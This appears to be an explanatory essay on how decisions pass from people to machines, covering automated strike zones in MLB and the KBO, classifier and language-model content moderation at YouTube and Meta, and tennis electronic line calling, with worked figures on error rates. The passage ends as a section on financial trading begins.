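Estimating umpires' error rate requires checking every call, challenged or not. Umpires called balls on 10.9% of pitches inside the strike zone in the 2024 season, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Wang and colleagues cite Umpire Scorecards ratings in which individual umpires' accuracy ranged from 91% to 96% in 2025. Both figures predate the official ABS zone, so neither is an exact baseline for 2026.

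Many clear mistakes still go uncorrected. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) examined calls that the machine would have overturned by one to three inches, where the team hurt by the call still had a challenge left. Batting teams challenged roughly 19% to 30% of these calls, and fielding teams 31% to 65%. Players have about a second to decide and cannot see the measured location. They may also be saving a challenge for later. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a first-inning pitch that was called strike three against Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals with two runners on base. Public tracking data put the pitch outside the zone and his team had both challenges left, but he didn't appeal and the inning ended.

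The machine nevertheless influences many more calls than it reviews. Before the season, an AARP article reported a prediction that umpires would tire of being overturned and would start calling pitches as they thought the machine would. Lee and colleagues found evidence of this in more than four million calls from 2015 to 2026. In 2026 the zone that umpires called shrank towards the ABS zone by more than expected from earlier trends. Near the edges, umpires got 19.9% of calls on the most common type of fastball wrong, down from an average of 27.1% over the previous 11 seasons.

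Umpires had mostly moved the boundary of the strike zone inwards, which removed many false strikes and few false balls. They don't seem to have become better at telling balls from strikes, because that would have made the boundary sharper, and it was only about as sharp as the existing trend predicted. After the machine overturned a call, umpires tended to adjust along the same edge of the zone for the rest of the game, but Lee and colleagues could not detect the adjustment at the start of the next game.

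This evidence cannot isolate the effect of the challenges, because the standard for judging umpires changed at the same time. Baseball Savant (2026), MLB's public data site, switched to the ABS zone that season, and so did Umpire Scorecards. Whatever the cause, umpires still have formal authority over the first call on every pitch, but the zone they call is now closer to the machine's. Counting only overturned calls would therefore miss most of the change in effective authority.

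### Korea hands over every call

The KBO took the step that MLB rejected and, since the start of the 2024 season, has had the machine judge every pitch that a batter doesn't swing at. Players cannot challenge its calls. The KBO had tested the system in its feeder league since 2020 and announced in 2023 that the calls were precise, consistent and quick enough for the top league, as The Korea Times' *KBO to adopt robot umpire, pitch clock in 2024* reported.

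The umpire still had to hear each call and announce it, and within weeks this caused a scandal. On 14 April 2024, in a game between the NC Dinos and the Samsung Lions, the system called a strike, but the home-plate umpire, Moon Seong-hoon, missed it. The Dinos' manager protested late because his team's tablet showed the machine's calls with a delay of several seconds. As the umpires conferred, a broadcast microphone picked up the crew chief, Lee Min-ho, telling Moon to pretend he had heard "ball" in his earpiece. The league fired Lee and suspended Moon and another umpire for three months without pay.

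The umpires had no authority over that pitch under the rules, but in practice they decided it because they controlled the only way for the machine's call to reach the game in time. A more accurate tracking system would not have changed this.

The league responded by giving each club an earpiece that relays the machine's calls at the same moment the umpire hears them, according to an April 2024 Korea Times report. If the announced call differs, a team official may ask for confirmation before the next pitch, or within 20 seconds if the inning has ended. The ABS official at each game may also step in. These officials can make sure the umpire announces the machine's decision correctly, but they cannot change it.

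Cho and Lee studied 1.2 million KBO pitches from 2021 to 2026 and found that the machine essentially eliminated three tendencies of human umpires. On borderline pitches, umpires had been 6.1 percentage points more likely to call a strike when the batter was well ahead in the count of balls and strikes, and 6.7 points less likely when the batter already had two strikes. They had also slightly favoured star batters, though the size of this effect depends on the method of analysis.

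The machine also moved the zone. Umpires had called nearly the same upper limit for everyone, about 102 centimetres above the ground for the shortest batters and 105 for the tallest. The machine scales the limit to height, which raised the limit for the tallest batters to 110. Umpires had called strikes on about 86% of pitches in the upper third of the machine's zone, while the machine called strikes on practically all such pitches. Pitchers responded within a season by throwing higher, but Cho and Lee found no clear change in when batters swung.

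Yet the effect on results was small, because few pitches land where the machine's calls differ from the umpires'. Even in the most affected matchup, left-handed pitchers against left-handed batters, the machine's rule would have added only one strike for every 23 batters. The walk rate was 8.9% in 2023 and 9.0% in 2024, whereas full ABS brought many more walks in Triple-A.

The dimensions of the zone probably explain much of the difference. The KBO's 2024 zone was four centimetres wider than the plate and covered 28.7% of the batter's height, compared with 24% in Triple-A for most of 2023. The KBO applies its height limits at both the middle and the back of the plate, so the two zones are not directly comparable. But the Korean figures suggest that the extra walks in Triple-A came from the zone MLB chose and were not an inevitable result of full automation.

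Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), in *The impact of the automated ball-strike system (ABS) on baseball*, reached a less reassuring result. They trained a neural network on the 2021 to 2023 seasons and used it to predict how 2024 would have gone without ABS. The real games were shorter but had more walks and hits than predicted. But the KBO also enlarged the bases, restricted where fielders could stand and tested a pitch clock in 2024. The fielding restrictions could have added hits, and the clock could have shortened games. Cho and Lee's analysis of the calls avoids this problem, because none of those changes affects whether a pitch is a ball or a strike.

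For 2025 the KBO lowered both the top and bottom of its strike zone by 0.6% of the batter's height, about a centimetre for most players, and it kept those limits in 2026.

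## Content moderation, where the machine decides first

Software on social platforms removes many posts before any person has seen them, and each removal stands unless somebody has it reversed. Moderation is at the primary stage for those posts, but the same software is only advisory for others. Platforms rarely publish the limits their software applies to billions of posts, or say when they change them. South Korea's baseball league, by contrast, publicly announced the new limits when it lowered its strike zone by a centimetre.

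### How a post comes down

A moderation decision begins when a user reports a post or software flags it. The software may recognise a copy of a known illegal image, but more often it is a classifier, a program trained on past decisions to recognise rule-breaking posts. The classifier gives each post a score between 0 and 1, estimating the chance that it breaks a particular rule.

The platform's staff set two thresholds for these scores. The system immediately removes posts that score above the upper threshold, leaves up those that score below the lower one, and queues the rest for human reviewers. The platform can also take a milder step, such as keeping a post out of search results, or a harsher one, such as disabling the account.

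The user then gets a notice and can appeal. YouTube gives creators 30 days to do so, and according to Google's *Transparency Report*, a human reviews each appeal and either upholds or reverses the removal.

The stage therefore depends on the score. It is advisory in the middle band and primary in the top one. The bottom band is also primary, because the software leaves those posts up by itself, but nobody reconsiders that decision unless a user complains.

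### Moving the threshold

Suppose a classifier scores 100,000 posts a day at 0.6 or higher, and reviewers see everything between 0.6 and the upper threshold. Suppose also that the scores are well calibrated, so nine in ten posts scoring 0.9 break the rule. The upper threshold then determines how many of the posts reviewers decide.

| Upper threshold | Posts removed automatically | Posts sent to reviewers | Innocent posts removed automatically |
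|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 200 |
| 0.90 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.80 | 70,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.60 | 100,000 | 0 | 14,000 |

When an engineer lowers the threshold from 0.98 to 0.80, the reviewers' share of these decisions falls from 80% to 30%, and most of the authority over doubtful posts moves to the machine. Automatic removals of innocent posts rise from 200 a day to 5,000, although reviewers would have wrongly removed some of those posts too. The platform can still describe its process in the same words, because it still combines people and technology, reviewers still work through a queue, and users can still appeal.

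The lower threshold attracts less attention because nobody receives a notice when a post stays up. If the platform raises it from 0.6 to 0.8, the queue shrinks by 30,000 posts a day, and about 21,000 of those posts break the rules but stay up unless somebody reports them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, described a similar step in 2025. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, the company was using language models to keep posts out of the review queue if it was "highly confident" they broke no rules, so that reviewers could concentrate on likelier violations.

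Mistakes can also multiply when the thresholds don't change. If slang changes and the share of posts scoring above 0.98 that break the rule falls from 99% to 90%, the system wrongly removes ten times as many posts.

### From spam filters to language models

Platforms began with user reports, paid reviewers and spam filters. Meta has used AI for years to detect spam and abusive posts, while paying moderators from companies such as Accenture to review other posts by hand (Bloomberg Law, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). Classifiers then took over most of the detection. YouTube (2018) reported that machines first detected 81% of the 7.8 million videos it removed from July to September that year. By the second quarter of 2020, the figure was 95% (Axios, *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*, 2020).

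Those percentages describe how the videos were found, not who decided to remove them. Before the pandemic, YouTube normally sent human reviewers the videos its software found.

Language models have since begun to take over the work of human reviewers. A classifier learns a pattern from labelled examples and often fails on satire or new slang. A language model can also read the written policy, apply it to a post in context and produce an explanation. It is therefore a candidate for reviewing the middle band, which platforms had reserved for people because classifiers couldn't handle it.

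### YouTube's 2020 reversal

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that every quarter the company's reviewers cleared millions of videos that its systems had flagged.

In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its human reviewers home. It announced that automated systems would temporarily remove some videos without human review, and warned that some of those videos would not have broken any rules and that appeals would be slower. To soften the change, it issued strikes, the penalties that can eventually cost a creator a channel, only when it had high confidence in a violation. This in effect set a higher threshold for punishing creators than for removing their videos. YouTube also said it might keep unreviewed videos out of search results and recommendations.

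Facebook and Twitter also relied on automation that month and gave similar warnings. Michigan Public (2020) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the company might be "a little less effective in the near term". WITNESS, a human-rights group that works with video, gave YouTube and Twitter some credit in *As content moderators go home content could go down* (2020) for being clear about the change and not treating the automated removals as reliable.

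Without enough reviewers, a platform has to settle most doubtful cases on the score alone. Let *s* be the chance that a post breaks the rules, *W* the harm of removing an innocent post, and *L* the harm of leaving a violating one up. Removing the post does less expected harm when *sL* is greater than (1 − *s*)*W*, which means when

*s* > *W* / (*W* + *L*).

The threshold should be 0.9 if a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a missed violation, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad.

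YouTube explained its choice in much the same way. It could limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up, or it could "cast a wider net". It chose the wider net and accepted the lowest accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where it thought a missed video did the most harm. Removals in those areas more than tripled.

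The enforcement reports show the result. Tubefilter (2020) gives the figures for late 2019, and *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (Tubefilter, 2020) gives those for 2020.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 24,000 | 22% |
| January to March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% |
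| April to June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% |

Removals rose 87% by these totals, though YouTube wrote that they had more than doubled. The rise in successful appeals is more informative. Creators appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters of 2020, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed in the later quarter.

As with baseball's challenges, the success rate covers only the decisions that people contested. Reinstated videos made up 1.4% of the quarter's removals, which is roughly a minimum for the error rate. Many of the uploaders who didn't appeal were presumably spammers with no grounds to do so. But if one in ten of the 11 million uncontested removals was a mistake, 1.1 million videos were wrongly left down, about seven times as many as YouTube restored. Appeals catch far fewer mistakes than the review they replaced, in which reviewers cleared millions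 of flagged videos without the creators having to do anything.

Removals of suicide-related content on Facebook and Instagram, by contrast, fell by 79%, and removals for child sexual abuse by almost half, according to Tubefilter, which cited the news site Protocol. The company apparently preferred to err on the side of removing less. The same sudden shortage of reviewers led one platform to give its software more authority and another to leave more posts up.

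By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans" and that the company relied on trained people for nuanced decisions about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment (Tubefilter, 2020). The reversal was partial, since machines still accounted for most takedowns. It was fairly easy because YouTube had kept about 10,000 reviewers.

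### Meta's current handover

Meta took some authority away from its software shortly before it began handing over more. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech. It also limited proactive enforcement, in which its systems act without a user's report, to illegal content and the most severe violations. It announced that it would require much higher confidence before its systems took a post down. Meta estimated at the time that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes.

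In March 2026, Meta promised to deploy more advanced AI across its apps over several years, once the systems consistently performed better than its existing methods, and to rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026) calls the goal "AI-first enforcement". Before a system makes real decisions, Meta compares the system's judgements with those of its most experienced reviewers.

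Meta's handover was well advanced by June. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that language models had replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta planned for them to handle nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement of the first half to 2025, while 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, dates it to 2026 and cites four people with knowledge of the plan.

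These percentages are shares of the cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, not of all moderation decisions, most of which no reviewer ever saw. The higher target covers only some kinds of content, although Social Media Today (2026) described it as a goal for moderation as a whole.

Meta's case rests partly on speed and scale. It says that in early tests the new systems found 5,000 attempted login scams a day that no review team had caught, and that they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. The old systems covered about 80 languages. Meta also argues that AI applies human judgement more consistently. Using AI also means fewer people have to look at the worst material. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), an Australian university newsletter, mentions 140 former moderators at one consultancy who were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Repetitive review of graphic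 content is among the first jobs Meta wants to hand over.

The Financial Times's sources expected Meta to save billions of dollars a year, which they saw as a way to help pay for AI investment. Meta disputes this. It is hard to separate the aim of saving money from the aim of improving moderation, because a model that only matched the contractors' performance would still save money. Meta is also giving up its contractors during the handover, so a reversal like YouTube's would be slower and more expensive.

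TikTok is also cutting reviewers. In July 2026 it revealed plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, largely in trust and safety, after several rounds of cuts to its moderation team in Singapore. It cited "the latest technological innovations", but RMIT notes that TikTok might also outsource more of the work to business partners. The job losses alone therefore don't show how much authority went to software and how much to cheaper workers elsewhere.

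### Accuracy figures that outsiders cannot check

Meta told the Financial Times that in tests since March its language models had made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. If reviewers misjudge 1,000 cases in 10,000, the models would misjudge 870. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the 13% is an average. The models could make fewer errors overall and still do much worse than people on posts in one dialect, which would harm the speakers of that dialect.

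Employees, however, told the newspaper that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that Meta was moving too fast and had too few measures of performance. Meta rejects this. In the same period, it told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own new model, Muse Spark. Results for one model are weak evidence about another, so the promise to test every system before deployment matters more after such a switch.

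Meta's published error rate doesn't settle the argument, because it doesn't measure the share of removals that are wrong. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced in a quarter. Meta calls this "enforcement precision", but precision normally means the share of removals that are correct. Suppose users post 300 billion items and Meta removes a billion, 200 million of them wrongly. Wrongful removals are then about 0.07% of all content, but one removal in five is wrong. Meta's January 2025 estimate, that one or two removals in ten were mistakes, was more informative.

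The integrity report also mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025. The drawback of an automated system's consistency is that a single fault affects every post it judges, whereas reviewers' mistakes are scattered. A fault may also mean that a threshold that was safe one day is unsafe the next.

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, has had early, confidential access to the new system. The board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research that will draw on this access, so outsiders may soon know somewhat more about the system. The board welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users, but called for independent oversight of the transition and for the data needed to assess performance accurately. As of October, it was still collecting public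 comments, and Meta's own tests remained the main evidence for the handover.

### Automating the review of new products

Meta has made a similar change to how it reviews new features and changes to its algorithms, which affect far more people than any single post. Teams of reviewers used to assess whether each one might violate privacy, harm minors or spread false information, and none reached users without their approval. In 2025 NPR obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

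Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then verifies that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

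This primary stage has an important weakness, because lenient decisions may go unchallenged. A user whose post disappears has good reason to appeal, but a product team has no reason to challenge a lenient decision, and the team usually decides whether to ask for a human review. Meta judges such teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at the company, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Meta's audits may catch some lenient decisions, though possibly after the product has launched.

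### Where people still decide

The usual argument for keeping people in moderation was that machines misread context, but that argument is getting weaker. Mohan relied on it in 2020, and the Oversight Board still lists sarcasm, humour and coded language among the weaknesses of language models and questions how they will perform in a crisis. Meta now claims that its systems can adapt to regional code words, niche subcultures and changing slang. If better models prove able to do this, this obstacle to handing over decisions will disappear without any change in the rules.

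People still make some other decisions, and better accuracy alone may not change that. Meta has promised that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and will handle reports to law enforcement. A false report to the police is harder to undo than the removal of a post, which a platform can reverse in seconds. Even in these decisions, people may play only a small part. Meta's apps sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the last quarter of 2025, or about 28,000 a day. The published total doesn't show how many of those reports a person checked.

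Meta guarantees that a human will make the final decision on an appeal only when an account has been disabled, although users can also appeal the removal of a single post. According to the Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, human reviewers usually handle users' appeals. If a model took over those appeals too, a user with no further appeal could lose a post without any human reviewing the removal. Meta would also lose a source of training data, because its models learned partly from reviewers' decisions on appeals.

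European Union law limits how far platforms can automate appeals. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires platforms above a certain size to let users complain about moderation decisions free of charge for at least six months. People who reported a post that the platform left up may also complain. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Users can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform.

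Article 17 requires a platform that removes a post to give the user its reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. Article 15 requires regular public reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. These rules make it harder for a platform to change a threshold unnoticed, although a single error rate for the whole platform could still hide large variations within it.

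Article 20(6) does not specify how much the staff must do. A reviewer who reads each complaint satisfies it, and arguably so does one who approves hundreds of a model's proposed answers an hour. Compliance therefore does not show that reviewers catch the model's mistakes. The article also does not restrict first decisions. A platform could lower its upper threshold until no post reached a reviewer before removal and still comply with the article, as long as qualified staff supervised the answers to complaints.

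## Tennis line calls, where the machine's decision is final

At most leading tennis tournaments, the machine's line call is final. Players cannot appeal it, whereas Facebook users can at least ask for a review when a post is removed.

A ball is in if it touches any part of the line. Until recently, up to nine line judges stood around the court to call whether balls were in or out, and a chair umpire beside the net could overrule them. Under electronic line calling, cameras track the ball and a recorded voice announces "out", or "fault" for a serve. If the ball is in, no call is made. The chair umpire still keeps the score and rules on other matters, such as whether a ball bounced twice.

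### How cameras place a bounce

The best-known tracking system, Hawk-Eye, uses six to ten cameras around the court. In each frame, software finds the pixels that show the ball. It combines the views of at least two cameras to get the ball's position in three dimensions, then fits a path through these positions. It estimates where the path met the ground and compares that spot with a model of the court's lines.

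The software usually has to estimate where the ball landed, because the cameras rarely catch the exact moment of the bounce. The fastest serves travel at about 150 miles per hour, so the ball would move some 67 centimetres between frames on a camera taking 100 frames a second.

The animation that spectators see shows none of this uncertainty. Collins and Evans warned in *You cannot be serious!* (2008) that people could mistake such pictures for a record of what happened, when they are calculated from imperfect data. Hawk-Eye's makers gave an average error of 3.6 millimetres but did not say how the errors were spread. Collins and Evans assumed a normal distribution (a bell curve), which implies a standard deviation of about 4.5 millimetres, so one estimate in 20 would be off by more than nine millimetres.

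In the 2007 Wimbledon final, officials called a shot by Rafael Nadal out. Nadal challenged the call, and the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye showed the ball in by one millimetre. His opponent, Roger Federer, asked the umpire to have the system turned off, but the umpire declined.

Under the same assumption, the chance that a call is wrong is Φ(−*d*/σ), where *d* is the measured distance from the edge of the line, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. The makers later claimed an average error of 2.2 millimetres, according to The Mary Sue's *Hawk-Eye, The Line-Calling Sports Camera, Might Not Be As Accurate*, and the table also shows the result for that figure.

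| Measured distance from the edge | Chance of a wrong call, 3.6 mm average error | Chance of a wrong call, 2.2 mm average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 41% | 36% |
| 3 mm | 25% | 14% |
| 5 mm | 13% | 3.5% |
| 10 mm | 1.3% | 0.01% |

On these figures, the call against Federer was only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, and the later improvement would barely have helped. But the system is almost always right when the ball lands a centimetre from the line.

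The International Tennis Federation, which tests line-calling systems, told Collins and Evans that a system could pass despite a wrong call on a ball within five millimetres of the line's outer edge, provided the measured position was off by no more than ten millimetres. A full test used roughly 100 bounces, and only about a tenth of them landed that close to the edge.

Collins and Evans wanted broadcasters to display the margin of error with every call. They also doubted that "in by one millimetre" meant anything at Wimbledon, where the line is paint on grass and the ball is furry. Most radically, they proposed that a machine should copy people's systematic errors and reduce only their random ones. For example, a fast ball can touch the line for an instant but skid and leave the ground well beyond it, so everyone sees it as out. They would have the machine call it out too. Major League Baseball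 did something similar when it adjusted its automated zone so that fewer low curveballs counted as strikes.

Tennis instead made the machine's measurement final. A decent argument for this is that somebody has to win the point, and random errors are as likely to hurt one player as the other. But this only justifies making the call final, and broadcasters could still show viewers how uncertain it was.

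### From television graphics to challenges

Broadcasters adopted Hawk-Eye before officials did, starting with cricket in 2001. As in baseball, the broadcasts soon exposed umpires' mistakes.

The 2004 US Open quarter-final between Serena Williams and Jennifer Capriati is the match most often credited with forcing a change. The chair umpire, Mariana Alves, overruled a line judge and called a Williams shot out, although television graphics showed it clearly in. Other doubtful calls went against Williams, who lost. The organisers apologised to her, and Alves umpired no more matches at the tournament.

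Tennis moved to the backup stage in 2006. The Hopman Cup, a team event in Australia, let players challenge line calls that January. The ATP Tour, the main men's circuit, followed in March at Key Biscayne, Florida, and the US Open followed later that year. A player typically had two or three challenges per set and lost one only when the machine upheld the original call.

### How officials changed under review

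Hawk-Eye was recording where balls landed at some tournaments before players were allowed to challenge calls. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024), Almog, Gauriot and colleagues used those records to compare officials' calls with and without the threat of review. They studied 698 men's singles matches played between 2005 and 2009, 109 from before review was introduced and 589 from after. By combining ball locations, point scores and challenge records, they reconstructed the original call on every close ball, whether or not a player challenged it.

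The study found no overall sign that officials took less care when a machine could correct them, which is one worry about having a backup. Among balls landing within 100 millimetres of the line, officials' error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Officials did, however, make different mistakes after review was introduced, because they became more likely to call close balls in. Before review, they wrongly called in about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out, and this share rose by 8.6 percentage points. The share of balls they wrongly called out, among those that landed up to 20 millimetres in, fell by 4.1 points.

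The most likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct than a wrong "in" call. If an official wrongly calls a ball in during a rally and the machine reverses the call, the point is over. A wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so after the reversal the chair umpire must judge whether the other player could have returned the ball, and either award the point or have it replayed. The losing player may well dispute that judgement in front of the crowd. Officials also adjusted within matches. After a public reversal, they shifted their calls away from the same mistake, and shifted further when it had been a wrong "out" call.

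This was not a randomised experiment, and almost all the matches without review were played before those with it. The shift shrank by about 30% when Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed under both systems, and in that smaller sample it could have been due to chance. A leading official from the time told them that nobody had instructed line judges to call more balls in, which removes one rival explanation. The average also hides that officials' error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points on serves, the fastest shots, when the ball landed within 20 millimetres of the line.

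The study also found that the challenge system left most wrong calls near the line uncorrected. Challenges reversed 34% of the wrong "in" calls and 22% of the wrong "out" calls. Officials made about 24 calls per match on balls within 100 millimetres of the line. Without review, about 3.3 of those calls were wrong. With review, about 3.0 were wrong at first and 2.2 stayed wrong.

A rough calculation suggests how many wrong calls full electronic calling would make. If bounces are spread evenly near the line, the expected number per match is λ*m*, where λ is the number of bounces per millimetre of distance from the line and *m* is the system's average error. The matches in the study had about 4.8 bounces within 20 millimetres on either side of the line, so λ is 4.8/40, or 0.12. The machine would make about 0.4 wrong calls per match with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, and about 0.26 with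 an average error of 2.2 millimetres.

So moving from challenges to full machine calling could remove most of the mistakes that challenges had left. This comparison assumes that the system is switched on, and it somewhat overstates the machine's advantage because the study measured officials against Hawk-Eye's own records and counted every disagreement as the official's mistake.

Collins and Evans raised the more cautious option of replaying a point whenever the system was less than, say, 99% sure. By the same arithmetic, this would affect two or three balls per match at the older error rate. That seems tolerable, but a replay gives a second chance to the player whom the evidence is against.

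### The pandemic removes the line judges

In 2017, the Next Gen ATP Finals in Milan, an event for young players, became the first tournament to hand every line call to the machine. RNZ (2025) describes this as an experiment and says wider adoption came only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

In 2020 the pandemic, rather than any sudden improvement in the cameras, gave organisers a reason to replace line judges. Tournaments wanted fewer people on court, and line judges were the largest group they could do without. The US Open that year kept them only on its two biggest courts. In 2021 the Australian Open became the first of the four Grand Slams, the sport's most important tournaments, to drop them from every court, and the US Open followed.

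Tournaments kept using electronic calling after the emergency ended. In 2025 the ATP Tour required it at all its events, and Wimbledon replaced its line judges with it after 147 years.

Baseball tried full automation in its minor leagues and retreated. Tennis kept it because players had already accepted Hawk-Eye's rulings on appeal for more than a decade, and because the line was already painted on the court, so nobody had to define a new boundary for the machine. Full automation also threatened no admired skill comparable to a catcher's framing. Line judges lost the most and had little say in the decision.

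### Centre Court, 6 July 2025

Wimbledon's new system failed in its first year, during a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia and Sonay Kartal of Britain. At 4–4 in the first set, Pavlyuchenkova was a point from winning her service game when Kartal hit a ball long. The system was off and did not call it out, Sky Sports reported.

The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped play and telephoned for advice. Television replays showed the ball was out, but Wimbledon had abolished the old review procedure along with the line judges, and he could not use video to settle the call. The rules let him make the call himself if the system failed to, and otherwise he had to have the point replayed. He had it replayed. Kartal won the point and then the game, and Pavlyuchenkova told Helwerth he had taken the game away from her. She went on to win the match.

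The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, found that an operator had mistakenly switched off tracking on part of one side of the court. The system missed three calls during that game. Helwerth had made two of them himself, but nobody had told him the system was off.

The fault was harder to notice than an incapacitated line judge would have been, because the system announces only balls that are out. It is silent when it is off, just as it is when every ball is in. The rules gave Helwerth authority over a line call when the machine failed, but he could not use that authority reliably without knowing that the machine had failed.

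The club apologised to both players and removed the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking manually. This should prevent the same accident, but it doesn't address other failures. Two days later, in a quarter-final between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov, the system announced "fault" in the middle of a rally. A ball boy was still crossing the court when Fritz began his serve, and the system had not registered the start of the point. It apparently classified a later forehand as a serve. The umpire had that point replayed too.

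Warner, in *Hawk-Eye complaints at Wimbledon?*, argued that the controversies were of human making and that technology's role in refereeing would only grow. He is right that the tracking did not misjudge Kartal's shot, but a tournament that hands over its line calls depends on operators and procedures as well as cameras. Accuracy tests of the cameras would not have revealed this weakness.

In 2026 Wimbledon began letting players request video review of the chair umpire's judgements, such as whether a ball had bounced twice, but the machine's line calls remained final.

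*US Open's new red-light system enhances service fault and out calls* (Dickson, 2026) describes lights on the net posts of the tournament's two largest courts that turn red for a fault or an out ball. The lights should make calls easier to notice when the crowd drowns out the recorded voice. They would not have exposed the Wimbledon failure, because the lights also stay off when the system is off.

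### Roland Garros keeps its line judges

The French Open is the only Grand Slam that still uses line judges and the only one played on clay, where a bouncing ball leaves a mark. If a call is in doubt, the umpire can climb down and inspect the mark. An umpire did so during Iga Swiatek's 2025 match against Elena Rybakina, according to the WTA, the main women's tour.

The tournament's director, Amélie Mauresmo, also doubts that tracking works well enough on clay. Fox Sports' *French Open chief Mauresmo backs human judgment after Ruud line-call controversy* describes clay as a surface that changes constantly with the weather, and Tennis Now's *Mauresmo* mentions its unevenness. The concern is reasonable because the software compares the ball's path with a model of the court. If wind or players' feet have moved the surface, the ball may touch down slightly earlier or later than the model predicts.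 Hawk-Eye's results on hard courts can't show how much this matters, and Almog and colleagues left clay tournaments out of their analysis.

The French Tennis Federation has another reason for keeping line judges, which would still apply if cameras improved. Its president, Gilles Moretton, told LaPresse (2025) that France was the best country at providing officials for the tour, and that he wanted to preserve its training system. The 2025 tournament used 404 officials. Tennis Temple quotes the federation as saying that 284 of them were French, chosen from about 30,000 who work at clubs and regional events. If the best line-judging jobs disappeared, fewer people might take up the work, which would hurt smaller tournaments that cannot afford cameras. The size of this effect is unclear.

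A dispute at Roland Garros on 31 May 2026 tested the policy. Casper Ruud had a set point at 8–7 in a tie-break against João Fonseca when the line judge called Fonseca's shot out. The chair umpire, Louise Engzell, overruled the call. The electronic system, which officials there do not use, then showed that the ball had landed out. Fonseca won the set and later the match. Pro Football Network's *‘Not 100% Reliable’* reports that former players including Jim Courier and Andy Roddick saw this as further proof that the tournament needed electronic calling.

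Mauresmo replied the next day that the machine was "not 100% reliable" on clay and that Ruud had not seemed shocked by the umpire's decision. Neither point answers the critics, because Ruud's reaction is weak evidence of where the ball landed, and a machine that makes mistakes may still make far fewer than people do. Tennis Majors' *The machine is not 100% reliable* (2026) reported that when asked whether the system was less reliable than the human eye, she said she had no answer.

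By contrast, the ATP requires electronic calling at its clay tournaments too, and the WTA reported in 2025 that most players favoured the technology. Years of use show that the system is practical on clay, but not how accurate it is. Players also still dispute calls because the ball leaves a visible mark. At the Madrid tournament in 2025, Alexander Zverev photographed a mark with his phone because he was sure the system had missed an out ball, and the umpire gave him a warning for it.

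A mark is imperfect evidence too, because its size and shape depend on how much loose clay the ball lands on. Testing both methods would require filming bounces on clay with high-speed cameras and comparing the tracking and the marks with the film. Until a tournament publishes such a test, both Mauresmo's doubts and the tours' confidence are plausible but unproven.

Tennis Majors understands that players would like consistent rules across tournaments, with the umpire able to overrule the machine when a mark plainly contradicts it. Allowing overrules would put clay-court tennis at the primary stage and bring back some of the arguments over marks that electronic calling was supposed to end, though probably only on a few points per match.

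The French federation may have to adopt electronic line calling if the players demand it. Moretton has said that the players are "driving the train" and that the federation would have to think again if they unanimously refused to play without it. Mauresmo said in June 2026 that she had received no real feedback pushing for electronic calling. She promised a review at the end of that month and said "we'll see" about the 2027 tournament.

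## Financial trading, where people set limits and machines decide

Programs in modern stock markets place and cancel orders in millionths of a second, too fast for people to watch every decision. People instead set limits on how much a program may buy or sell and at what prices, and they can switch it off.

This arrangement came from two handovers to machines. Exchanges handed over the matching of buyers with sellers, and trading firms handed over the choice of what to buy or sell. Either can happen without the other, since a person can type an order into a fully electronic exchange, and a program can send an order to a dealer on a trading floor.

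### From specialists to the Hybrid Market

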